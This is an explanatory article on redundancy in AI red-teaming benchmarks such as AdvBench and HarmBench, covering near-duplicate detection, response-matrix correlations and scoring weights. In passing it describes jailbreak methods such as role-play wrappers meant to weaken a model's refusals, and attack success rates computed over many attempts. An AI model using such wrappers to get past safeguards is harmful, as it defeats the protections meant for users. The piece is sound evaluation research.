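# Redundancy and marginal information in large AI red-teaming prompt collections

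## What does it mean for a red-teaming prompt to be redundant?

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. The practice began in military war games and spread to computer security, and developers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A tester sends the model a request it should refuse, such as one for help with a phishing scam, and checks the response. Testers keep these requests, which accumulate into collections that anyone can run against the next model.

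Some red-teaming prompt collections are now very large, and many of their prompts repeat one another. A repeated prompt costs as much to run and judge as a new one. Whether that money is wasted depends on what the tester wants to find out and on what counts as a repeat, since two prompts can share their wording or only their results.

### How the collections grow

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or use red-teaming prompt collections. Some wrote their prompts from scratch, some reworked older sets, and some took prompts from people's conversations with models, and each method introduces its own kind of repetition.

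AdvBench, one of the best-known sets, holds 520 requests. According to an appendix in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), its makers wrote 50 harmful requests themselves, then repeatedly showed a language model five of them and had it write ten more. A model continuing a list of five examples will tend to stay close to them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote the prompts in *HarmBench* by hand from a summary of four companies' usage policies, producing 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. They modelled 200 of these on earlier collections, including AdvBench.

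*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. Language models drafted five to ten base prompts per category, and people edited them. One of the same models then rewrote each base prompt twice, once in an uncommon dialect and once with an appeal to authority ("According to numerous cybersecurity experts..."). If every base prompt kept both variants, the 5,694 prompts contain 1,898 distinct requests. The repetition is deliberate, because a model may refuse the plain version of a request and comply with the dialect version.

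SafetyBench is larger still, with 11,435 multiple-choice questions. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023, *SafetyBench*) took them from older datasets and school exams and had ChatGPT write about 3,500 more. They compared the ChatGPT questions with one another and discarded those that shared too many short runs of words. The prompts in the Anthropic Red Team set come from conversations in which people tried to make Anthropic's models misbehave. The original release recorded attacks on 12 model configurations. A public leaderboard now reuses the transcripts as a fixed list for every model (Stanford AIMS Lab, *Anthropic Red Team*).

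Merging datasets can also create redundancy. *RedBench* pools 37 existing datasets into 29,362 prompts and sorts them into 22 risk categories and 19 domains. Many more could be merged. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to test leading models by March 2024. *UnifiedBench* (Sá, Senna and colleagues, 2026) combines AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench into 810 prompts. Pooling usefully brings incompatible categories into a common scheme, but the pooled datasets are often related. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) lists JailbreakBench among the derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench, so merging the three partly combines datasets with their own derivative. The number of prompts in a pooled set is therefore a poor guide to how many different things it tests.

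### From a response to a score

A prompt can't measure safety unless someone or something decides whether the response was safe, so *item* here means a prompt together with the rule that scores the response to it. The *judge* is whatever applies the rule: a search for stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier, a language model with instructions, or a person. Two benchmarks can therefore use the same requests but have different items. HarmBench applies various attack methods to each request and scores the results with its own classifier. The HELM Safety leaderboard sends the same 400 requests directly and uses a different classifier, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page.

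Automated judges make mistakes, and different judges make different ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges on 596 responses that people had already labelled. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the unsafe responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was safe. Three general chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the unsafe responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges against 6,642 human labels and found that they often did little better than chance on responses to adversarial attacks. That sample was hard because people labelled only responses that a first automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Adding more prompts does not correct a judge's bias. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives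 an example with two models that each truly fail half the time and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two models, their measured failure rates average 60% and 46%, however long the test is.

The verdicts go into a *response matrix*, a table with one row per model and one column per item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats this table as the common form of all AI evaluation. In what follows, 1 stands for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The usual score is the average of a model's row:

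$$\text{score}(m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_{mj}$$

where $x_{mj}$ is the verdict on model $m$ for item $j$ and $N$ is the number of items. With one response per prompt, the *attack success rate* is simply one minus this score.

When each prompt gets several attempts, a report has to state whether its success rate is per attempt or per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues critique a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of prompts and its rival on 31%. The first method got 392 responses to each prompt and could submit the most promising one, while the second got only one response. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time, so the two percentages measure different things.

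### Two kinds of overlap

*Wording overlap* is similarity between the texts of two items, which a tester can measure before running any models. A *near-duplicate* is an item whose text passes a stated threshold of similarity with another item's text. *Response overlap* is similarity between two columns of the response matrix, meaning that the same models pass both items and the same models fail both. Measuring it requires results from several models.

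A made-up example with six prompts and four models shows how the two can differ. P2 is a request for a phishing email, P3 is the same request in different words, and P4 is about harassing a neighbour.

| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 (P2 reworded) | P4 (another topic) | P5 | P6 | All six | Without P3 | Without P3 and P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
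| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/6 | 2/5 | 2/4 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/4 |

P2 overlaps with P3 in both senses but with P4 only in the responses, so a program that compares texts would never pair P2 with P4. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) were early to point out, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, that two tasks, "or two hundred", may look different but test the same skill, and that the resulting bias in the average is discovered only after the fact.

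With four models, though, matching columns are weak evidence of redundancy. If exactly two of the four models pass each of two unrelated items, and chance alone decides which two, the columns will match one time in six. P4 may draw on the same weakness as P2, or the match may be luck. A fifth model could settle this by failing one and passing the other.

### Repetition as a hidden weight

Model B beats model C by 4 to 2 across the six items. Removing the reworded P3 shrinks the lead to 3 to 2, and removing P4 as well produces a tie. The two models differ on only four items, of which P2, P3 and P4 favour B and P5 favours C. B's lead therefore depends on counting P2, P3 and P4 separately, although all three may test the same thing.

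In general, if the items fall into groups whose members always draw the same verdict, the plain average becomes

$$\text{score}(m)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{N}\,x_{mg}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of items in group $g$ and $x_{mg}$ is the model's shared verdict on them. The share $n_g/N$ is a weight, and nobody chose it. In the table, the pattern common to P2, P3 and P4 carries half of the score. Had the collector skipped P3 and P4 and reworded P5 twice instead, there would still be six items, and C would beat B by 4 to 2.

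Golchin and Wetter argue that near-duplicates make safety scores too optimistic, because a model's refusal of one already shows how it handles that request. In the table, P3 raises the scores of A and B, which pass it, and lowers those of C and D, which fail it. This suggests that duplicates inflate a score only when they copy prompts the model already handles well. That seems to be the case on AdvBench, where the ten models Golchin and Wetter tested complied with fewer than 4% of the original requests on average.

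Averaging across whole benchmarks adds another set of accidental weights. The overall HELM Safety score is the plain mean of five benchmark scores. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) lists 100 items for one of these benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests, and 1,000 for another, Anthropic Red Team. One SimpleSafetyTests prompt therefore affects the overall score as much as ten Anthropic Red Team prompts.

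One response is to use a scoring rule that doesn't change when items are copied. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed one based on an imagined game in which one player picks a model and the other picks items to make it look bad. The rule scores the models against the second player's best strategy. But in the table above, the second player would always pick P6, which every model fails, so all four models would tie at zero. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises the more general objection that if copies never count, a tester loses a way to give important tasks more weight.

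*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) takes a milder approach, in which similar tasks share weight and dissimilar tasks keep theirs. The tester chooses the measure of similarity, and here that choice decides the result. In the simplest version, where clones split a single vote, judging similarity by wording gives P2 and P3 half a vote each, and B stays ahead of C. Judging it by responses gives P2, P3 and P4 a third of a vote each, and B and C tie. Which measure is right depends on what the test is for.

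### What one more prompt adds

*Marginal information* is how much one more item reduces uncertainty about a stated question, given the items already used. In the notation of information theory, for a question $Q$, past responses $x_S$ and a new response $x_j$,

$$\text{marginal information}=H(Q\mid x_S)-H(Q\mid x_S,x_j)$$

where $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains on average. If the tester could have predicted the new response with certainty from the old ones, the difference is zero whatever the question. Short of that, the same item can be worth a lot for one question and nothing for another. Three questions come up again and again in safety testing.

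The first is which model is safer. P1 and P6 don't help answer this, since every model passes P1 and every model fails P6. Spagliardi and colleagues say that in real benchmarks, too, only items on which models disagree help to rank them. When they build short tests, they first remove items whose results barely vary across models. The same pattern appears across whole benchmarks in the HELM Safety scores that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists for six models. Scores range only from 0.92 to 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, but from 0.40 (Grok-4) to 0.98 (GPT-5) on HarmBench, which accounts for about four fifths of the gap between those two models in the overall average. Ranking the six models by HarmBench alone gives nearly the same order as ranking them by all five benchmarks. Item response theory, a family of statistical models borrowed from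 educational testing, is meant to measure how much an item such as P2 helps with ranking.

A tester may instead want to know how often a model fails. P1 and P6 then matter a great deal. Removing them keeps the models in the same order, but A's attack success rate falls from 17% to zero and D's rises from 83% to 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the attack success rate as an estimate of a probability over some distribution of harmful requests, which someone has to specify. If phishing requests really are twice as common as the others, counting P2 and P3 separately gives about the right answer, though running P2 once and doubling its weight would take fewer runs. If the distribution is meant to span many topics, P4 belongs in the sample however closely its column matches P2's, because dropping it would leave one topic out of the estimate.

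The last purpose is finding failures nobody knew about. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this kind of red teaming from measurement, since one example of a model misbehaving can be valuable without any percentage attached. For this purpose P6, which is useless for ranking, is the best prompt in the collection because it is the only one that model A fails. P3 mostly confirms what P2 already showed about C and D. P4 shows that those two models also fail on harassment, which a developer who had looked only at phishing would want to know. How new this discovery is depends on the cause. If the same weakness causes both the phishing and harassment failures, they belong to one *failure family*, and a single repair might fix both. The two identical columns don't show whether the cause is the same, so somebody has to read the responses to find out.

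## How much do safety prompts repeat one another in wording?

Measuring wording overlap takes little compute, but different methods can give completely different results for the same two prompts. The measurement matters most when estimating a failure rate, because the precision of that estimate depends on how many different requests the collection contains. For ranking models or finding new failures, the models' responses matter more than the prompts' wording.

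### Matching the text

The simplest method is to search for identical prompts after normalising the text, which means removing differences that don't matter, such as capital letters and extra spaces. A computer can do this in one pass through even a very large pool, but it misses copies that differ by a single word. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 200 queries this way in *FUSE*, a framework for testing models' knowledge and disclosure of dangerous chemistry and biology, and found no duplicates. A looser comparison marked 38 of the same queries as redundant.

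The looser comparison cuts each prompt into *shingles*, which are overlapping runs of characters, and computes the Jaccard similarity of the two sets:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard similarity of two prompts is the number of shingles (short runs of characters) that both contain, divided by the number that at least one contains. Jin and colleagues lowercase the text, delete the spaces and use shingles of eight characters. For example, "Write a poem about a cat" and "Write a poem about a dog" each become 19 characters long, with 12 shingles ("writeapo", "riteapoe" and so on). Their first 16 characters are the same, so they share nine shingles. Each has three others, so the similarity is 9/15, or 0.60.

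"Compose some verses about a cat" is much closer in meaning to the first sentence, but the two share only 2 of 29 shingles, for a similarity of 0.07. Jaccard similarity detects copying but misses almost all paraphrase. The score also depends on the unit being compared. Using whole words instead of shingles, the same two comparisons give 0.67 and 0.38, so the same threshold means something different for each unit.

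Prompt length also changes the similarity score. Swapping one three-letter word in the middle of a 55-letter prompt gives a similarity of 0.66 between the old and new versions, while the same swap in a 700-letter prompt gives 0.97. At a threshold of 0.80, only the long pair counts as duplicates. Real collections differ this much in length. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports median prompt lengths between 55 and 136 characters in three of the five collections it covers and above 700 in the other two.

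Many adversarial prompts are harder to compare because they put the request inside a long wrapper, such as a role-play scene meant to weaken the model's refusal. If the wrapper has 900 characters and the request has 100, two requests with nothing in common score 0.82 when they share the wrapper. A bare request scores only 0.09 against the wrapped version of itself. A tester can avoid both errors by comparing the requests without their wrappers, provided the collection stores them separately.

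### Searching a large pool

Comparing each of $N$ prompts with every other takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 19,900 for the 200 queries in FUSE and about 431 million for the 29,362 prompts in *RedBench*. Two techniques, usually used together, reduce the work.

*MinHash* replaces each prompt's shingles with a short signature. A hash function assigns every possible shingle a fixed, random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each prompt. Every shingle found in either of two prompts is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two prompts' minimums agree exactly when the shingle with the smallest number occurs in both, so the chance that they agree equals their Jaccard similarity $J$. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each prompt a signature of 100 numbers, and the share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates $J$ with a standard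 error of at most 0.05.

*Locality-sensitive hashing* then avoids most of the comparisons. The program splits each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers and compares two prompts only if they agree on every number in at least one band. The chance of that is

$$P(\text{compared})=1-(1-J^{r})^{b}$$

With 20 bands of five numbers, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 has a 99.96% chance of being compared. A pair at 0.5 has a 47% chance, and a pair at 0.2 has less than a 1% chance. The method can miss duplicates, but with sensible settings it rarely misses close ones.

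Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, used this combination to merge seven public sources of harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. They compared sets of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of characters, and ended with about 43,000 prompts. They wanted to keep repeated prompts and lightly edited attack templates from giving some sources and attack styles too much weight. Their description of this step omits the threshold and the number of prompts removed, so it doesn't show how repetitive the seven sources were.

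### Comparing vocabulary and meaning

Shingles treat every stretch of text alike, even a stock opening that half the collection uses. *TF-IDF* (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives common words less weight. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers, one for each word $t$:

$$w_{t}=f_{t}\cdot\log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

where $f_t$ is how often the word occurs in the prompt, $N$ is the number of prompts and $n_t$ is the number of prompts that contain the word. The similarity of two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their lists,

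$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when the prompts have no weighted word in common. If every prompt in a collection began "Write a poem about a", those words would have a weight of $\log 1=0$, and the cat and dog poems, at 0.60 by shingles, would drop to zero. (Many programs add a constant so that common words keep a little weight.) This suits a tester who regards the opening as packaging and the subject as the content. But TF-IDF still treats "poem" and "verses" as unrelated words.

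*Sentence embeddings* are lists of numbers meant to capture the meaning of sentences. A neural network produces them, and it is trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The tester then takes the cosine as before. Golchin and Wetter used a small public model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 because safety prompts often begin alike, and with some other embedding models the common openings can make every pair look similar.

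Embeddings can match a poem with some verses, but they also match prompts that a person might consider different. In *TAP*, Preeti, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) trained a model partly on harmful prompts and checked whether 144 HarmBench prompts held back for testing closely resembled any of the training data. Using the same embedding model, they found two matches above 0.90. Both came from a template for requesting a passage from a book, but the books differed. *Chamber of Secrets* matched *Sorcerer's Stone*, and *A Clash of Kings* matched *A Game of Thrones*.

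The measured overlap between two prompt collections depends on the comparison method. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) describes a safety filter for small models that run on phones, and its appendix compares the filter's dataset with AdvBench in two ways. With embeddings, the average similarity was 0.13, and 26 of the 122,000 pairs were highly similar. With TF-IDF, the average was 0.005, and no pair was highly similar.

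### From matched pairs to groups

Each of these methods produces a list of matching pairs, and the tester still has to decide how many distinct prompts there are. One common approach treats every match as a link and every set of linked prompts as one group. The trouble is that links form chains. Consider four sentences:

- Write a poem about a cat.
- Write a poem about a dog.
- Write a story about a dog.
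- Tell a story about a dog.

Each of the four sentences has a Jaccard similarity of 0.67 with the next when compared by whole words. A threshold of 0.6 therefore puts all four in one group, even though the first and last share only "a" and "about" and have a similarity of 0.25. A longer chain can group prompts that share no words.

A stricter procedure goes through the list and keeps each prompt unless it matches one already kept. That leaves two of the four sentences. The share of prompts with at least one near-duplicate, however, is 100%, since every sentence matches a neighbour. These are all reasonable ways to count, and published figures mix them, so "45% duplicated" doesn't mean that a tester could delete 45% of the prompts. If every duplicated prompt had exactly one partner, the tester could delete only half of the duplicated prompts.

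### AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter measured the share of prompts with at least one match in the same collection. In AdvBench, over 11% of the 520 prompts had a match at a similarity threshold of 0.99, and over 45% had one at 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% had no match.

An embedding score has no natural scale, so Golchin and Wetter compared these numbers with results from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. They drew a random sample of the same size, because a prompt is more likely to have a close match in a larger collection. At 0.85, nearly 94% of the maths problems were unique. They repeated the analysis with 200 HarmBench prompts and found that 16% had a match at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of 200 maths problems.

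AdvBench is far more repetitive than HarmBench, probably because a language model wrote most of it, while people wrote HarmBench. Many of the most frequent phrases that Golchin and Wetter listed for the two sets together are stock wording, such as "step-by-step instructions" and "without getting caught", which few real criminals would put in a request.

Golchin and Wetter call the maths baseline lenient, arguing that maths problems don't need to be as varied as attacks. But it is also harsh, because a GSM8K problem is a story of several sentences with its own names, objects and quantities, whereas an AdvBench prompt is a single sentence about wrongdoing. Short sentences on one theme tend to have similar embeddings even when they request different things, so one-sentence harmless requests would make a fairer comparison. This objection matters somewhat at a similarity threshold of 0.85 but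 little at 0.95 or 0.99, where the matched prompts are nearly the same sentence.

The result for HarmBench also depends heavily on the threshold. For their later experiments, Golchin and Wetter removed duplicates at a threshold of 0.90, keeping one random prompt from each group. This cut AdvBench from 520 prompts to 207 but removed none of HarmBench's 200, so a 0.05 change in the threshold reduced HarmBench's share of duplicates from 16% to zero.

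They chose 0.90 because they judged that prompts matching above it had similar sentence structures and identical malicious intent. The book passages in *TAP*, scored with the same embedding model, are a counterexample, since a language model may have memorised one book and not the other. No cutoff is likely to suit every kind of request, and a tester who wants a defensible one has to read pairs above and below it. The figure of 207 may also be too low, because Golchin and Wetter's rule puts a prompt in a group if it matches at least one other member, which allows chains like the one from the cat poem to the dog story.

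AdvBench loses three fifths of its 520 prompts at a similarity threshold as high as 0.90, so it contains far fewer than 520 separate tests. Golchin and Wetter note that this is a further problem for studies that run a small subset to save money, because many of the sampled prompts can come from the same group of similar prompts. However, deleting the near-copies also loses information. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found that rewording a request can change whether a model refuses it.

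### Repetition from a single source

The 200 queries in FUSE are open-ended questions that Jin and colleagues took from several existing benchmarks. Using a Jaccard threshold of 0.80, they found duplicates only among the 66 queries from ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols. Those 66 fell into 28 groups, the largest with 12 members.

Of the 200 queries, 48 had a near-duplicate, and keeping one from each group of near-duplicates would remove 38 and leave 162. Jin and colleagues conclude that an error margin calculated for 200 independent queries is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{200/162}=1.11$. This small correction assumes that the remaining 162 are fully independent. Whether they are is a question for the statistics of clustered samples.

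The duplicates affected the models' scores more than their ranking. Jin and colleagues recalculated the results for 12 models so that the queries in each group of duplicates shared the weight of one query. The ranking by expected harm hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means an identical order). Expected harm combines how often a model complies with how harmful its answers are. But the share of queries on which Claude Opus 4.5 refused or returned nothing rose from 23.0% to 28.4%. Those two percentages are consistent only if the model answered all 48 repeated queries.

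So the duplicates made this model look less safe, whereas Golchin and Wetter warn of inflated safety scores. The copies all came from one source, and the models seldom refused questions from it. Jin and colleagues write that duplication does not shift such averages in expectation, but that would be true if the copies were a random sample of the queries. A tester could have ignored the duplicates here when only ranking the models, but not when reporting how often a model refuses.

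Jin and colleagues also compared the 200 queries with the 298 scenarios in another part of the test. No scenario reached a similarity of 0.50 with any query, which they take to mean that the two parts pose different questions. This is weak evidence if the scenarios are much longer than the queries, because a short text scores low against a long one even when the long one contains all of it. Jin and colleagues did not look for duplicates among the scenarios themselves or among the 3,773 multiple-choice questions that make up the rest of the test.

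### Why a low average can hide many copies

Some researchers summarise a collection by the average similarity over all pairs of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public archive of chatbot conversations. Similarity within the benchmarks averaged 0.18 by TF-IDF and 0.19 by embeddings. Similarity between the benchmarks and the user queries averaged 0.057 and 0.055.

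Benchmark prompts are therefore more than three times as similar to one another as they are to ordinary queries. Part of that gap must come from subject matter, since prompts on a single theme will resemble one another more than they resemble general chat. Kaur adds that the archive represents ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attackers' requests.

An average of 0.19 sounds low for a pair of benchmarks that includes AdvBench, where 45% of the prompts have a match at 0.95. Kaur used the same embedding model as Golchin and Wetter, so the explanation can't be a difference in embeddings. The two results are compatible because nearly all pairs in a collection are pairs of unrelated prompts. Suppose a collection of $N$ prompts consists of groups of $m$ near-copies. The average similarity is then

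$$\bar{s}=s_{\text{far}}+\frac{m-1}{N-1}\,(s_{\text{near}}-s_{\text{far}})$$

where $s_{\text{near}}$ is the similarity within a group and $s_{\text{far}}$ is the similarity between prompts from different groups. With 520 prompts in groups of five, a similarity of 0.95 within groups and 0.15 between them, the average is 0.156. Had there been no copies at all, it would have been 0.150. Every prompt in this imaginary collection is a near-copy of four others, and the average barely moves.

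The FUSE queries show the same thing with real data. Fewer than 1% of the pairs (155 of 19,900) reach a similarity of 0.50, yet 24% of the queries have a near-duplicate at 0.80. A better summary is the distribution of prompts' similarities to their closest neighbours. Preeti and colleagues reported this for their 144 HarmBench prompts. The median similarity to the nearest training prompt was 0.57, four prompts reached 0.80, and the highest value was 0.95.

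### Borrowing between collections

Repetition also occurs between collections. Golchin and Wetter name JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT, SG-Bench and SORRY-Bench as the main derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench. They report that 25 of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts come directly from AdvBench. They left those 25 out when they tested models on both sets, to avoid counting the same prompt twice.

Preeti and colleagues found almost the same number with a different method. They compared each StrongREJECT prompt with a training pool of 2,851 prompts: 509 from AdvBench, 256 from HarmBench, 90 from JailbreakBench and about 2,000 paraphrases by a language model. Of the StrongREJECT prompts, 26 had a TF-IDF similarity of at least 0.8 to a prompt in the pool. The median prompt's highest similarity was 0.22, and for 90% of prompts it was 0.55 or lower. StrongREJECT thus seems to have taken about 8% of its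 prompts whole from AdvBench and otherwise to share little wording with the pool.

In the same comparison, only 90 of JailbreakBench's 100 prompts are in the pool under its own name, but all 100 have a match of at least 0.8 there. The other ten were probably already in the pool as AdvBench or HarmBench prompts. If so, at least a tenth of JailbreakBench repeats those older sets.

HarmBench has much less wording in common with the rest of the pool. Of the 144 held-back prompts, 113 had no neighbour with a similarity above 0.65. But Preeti and colleagues had already screened the pool for prompts with the same first 60 characters, so exact copies could not appear in this result. Mazeika and colleagues also modelled many of HarmBench's behaviours on earlier collections, and comparing wording is a poor way to detect borrowed ideas, so the low scores may only mean that they reworded what they borrowed.

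Kaur also measured the distance between AdvBench and HarmBench, using statistics that compare whole sets of prompts instead of individual pairs. The distances between the two benchmarks ranged from 0.014 to 0.022, and those between the benchmarks and the user queries from 0.014 to 0.020. Kaur describes the benchmarks as samples from a narrow and partly redundant region of adversarial prompts. The distances don't fit that description well, because they put AdvBench about as far from HarmBench as from everyday chat. There is strong evidence of repetition within AdvBench, but no strong evidence that HarmBench repeats AdvBench.

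### Collections that cover different harms

Bennion and colleagues set out to map how collections differ in the harms they emphasise. They took five recent public sets, AEGIS 2.0, BeaverTails, AILuminate, GretelAI and WildGuardMix, and calculated that they needed about 1,600 prompts from each. They converted the prompts to embeddings, reduced these to two dimensions and clustered them with k-means, a standard algorithm. One criterion supported five clusters and another six, and they chose six. GPT-4 then named the clusters from a few sample prompts, with labels such as privacy, illegal weapons, hate, and suicide and self-harm.

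The five sets were spread unevenly over the clusters. GretelAI leaned heavily towards privacy and WildGuardMix towards self-harm. A tester estimating a failure rate over many kinds of harm would get a skewed result from either set alone, and would learn more by adding the other set than by adding more prompts of the same kind.

The clusters are less distinct than they look on a map. Bennion and colleagues report a moderate silhouette score of 0.47, on a scale from −1 to 1 that compares each prompt's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The score probably overstates the separation, because they tried several embedding models and settings and picked a combination with one of the highest scores. They also acknowledge that compressing the embeddings loses information. Some of the separation may reflect the format of the prompts rather than the harm they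 describe, since GretelAI and WildGuardMix are the only two sets with long prompts.

Their analysis is also at the level of topics. Two sets can emphasise different harms even if each is full of near-copies. A cluster of prompts about self-harm, for example, may hold a thousand different requests or a hundred requests in ten versions each. None of the five sets is AdvBench or HarmBench, so the finding doesn't conflict with Golchin and Wetter's. Pooling the five would let a test cover a wider range of harms, but the tester would still have to search for near-duplicates.

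## Do differently worded prompts tell evaluators different things?

After a tester removes near-duplicates, the remaining prompts differ in wording, but the same models may still pass and fail them. The only way to find out is to measure response overlap by comparing models' results across prompts. Response overlap matters most for ranking models. It's a poor guide to failure rates, because the results on two prompts can be closely related even if models fail one of them far more often.

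### Comparing two prompts

To compare two items, a tester counts the models that pass both ($n_{11}$), fail both ($n_{00}$), or pass only one of them ($n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$). The correlation between the items' columns in the response matrix is then

$$\phi=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

The correlation between two prompts is 1 when their columns match, −1 when they are opposites, and 0 when a model's result on one prompt doesn't help predict its result on the other. In the earlier example with six prompts and four models, the phishing request P2 and the harassment request P4 have a correlation of 1, while P2 and P5 have a correlation of 0. P1's correlation with any other prompt is undefined, because every model passes P1 and the formula therefore divides by zero.

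Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, define redundancy in wording and in results side by side. They were looking for ways to test general ability with up to 200 times less data. The *text redundancy* of prompts $i$ and $j$ is the inner product of their embeddings, and their *ranking redundancy* is the correlation between the models' results on them:

$$T_{ij}=e_i\cdot e_j \qquad R_{ij}=\rho(r_i,r_j)$$

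Here $e_i$ is the embedding of prompt $i$, and $r_i$ lists each model's result on that prompt. For embeddings of length one, text redundancy is the cosine similarity described earlier. Ranking redundancy is another name for response overlap. For pass/fail results, the usual correlation coefficient is $\phi$.

Wang and colleagues describe a whole benchmark by averaging each measure over all pairs of prompts. As with wording, the average can be low even when the benchmark contains many small groups of copies. They also drop the sign of the correlation before averaging, so two prompts with opposite results count as redundant. That would be a mistake in safety testing, where opposite results can reveal a trade-off.

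Differences in difficulty also distort $\phi$. Suppose half of the models pass a hard prompt, 90% pass an easy one, and every model that passes the hard prompt also passes the easy one. The two prompts could measure the same thing at different levels, yet their correlation is only 0.33. A low correlation between two single prompts is therefore weak evidence that they test different things.

### Comparing whole benchmarks

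Scores based on hundreds of prompts are steadier, so most researchers correlate benchmarks instead of single items. They usually calculate the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) did this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models on six tests of general ability. Two of the tests, BBH (reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (mostly academic knowledge), had a correlation of 0.96.

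These correlations depend on which models are in the sample. On the same leaderboard, a maths test and a reasoning test called MuSR correlate at −0.64 among 188 mostly well-known models and at about +0.5 among all 4,576. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, found a similar dependence in models that process images. On one benchmark, most pairs of tasks had correlations above 0.6 among the 50 weakest models, but the correlations were noticeably lower among the 50 strongest. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that when weak models improve, they improve at everything. A set of prompts can therefore look redundant because evaluators tried it on weak models.

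Correlations based on only a few models can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. One score measured how well models avoid false alarms when judging whether an agent behaved safely, and another measured how well they refuse harmful tasks. The correlation between the two scores was −0.64 among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 among 18. With only seven models, a correlation of −0.64 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.94 to +0.22, so it was weak evidence of a trade-off.

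### Counting independent scores

Eight benchmarks have 28 pairwise correlations, which are hard to take in at a glance. Sha and Zhao reduce such a table to one number, the *effective dimensionality*. They put the results in a table with one row per test and one column per model, then subtract each row's average so that only differences between models remain. A standard technique called singular value decomposition breaks the table into separate patterns of variation, each with a strength $\sigma_i$. The share of the variation due to pattern $i$, written $p_i$, is its squared strength divided by the sum of all the squared strengths. The effective dimensionality is

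$$ED=\frac{1}{p_1^2+p_2^2+\dots}$$

The result is 1 if one pattern accounts for all the differences between models, and $K$ if $K$ patterns contribute equally. For two scores with equal spread and a correlation of $\rho$, the formula simplifies to $2/(1+\rho^2)$. Two unrelated scores therefore count as 2, two scores correlated at 0.5 count as 1.6, and a pair as closely correlated as BBH and MMLU-Pro counts as 1.04.

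The six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard have an effective dimensionality of 1.66, so they amount to about 1.7 independent scores. Within seven subgroups of the models, the figure ranged from 1.49 to 2.20.

A score can add little to the effective dimensionality and still affect how models rank. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, but the leading model drops to fourth place and 1,477 models move by more than 100 places. The figure for the six scores also describes only benchmark totals. When Sha and Zhao split the benchmarks into 43 subtasks and used the smaller set of 188 models, they got an effective dimensionality of 4.5. They treat the measure as a quick check for redundancy, not a count of skills, partly because difficulty distorts pass/fail data and makes it look more varied than it is.

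The formula also squares $\rho$, so it treats two scores correlated at −0.9 as just as redundant as two correlated at +0.9. Sha and Zhao therefore advise testers to look at the correlations as well, and to keep pairs with strong negative correlations.

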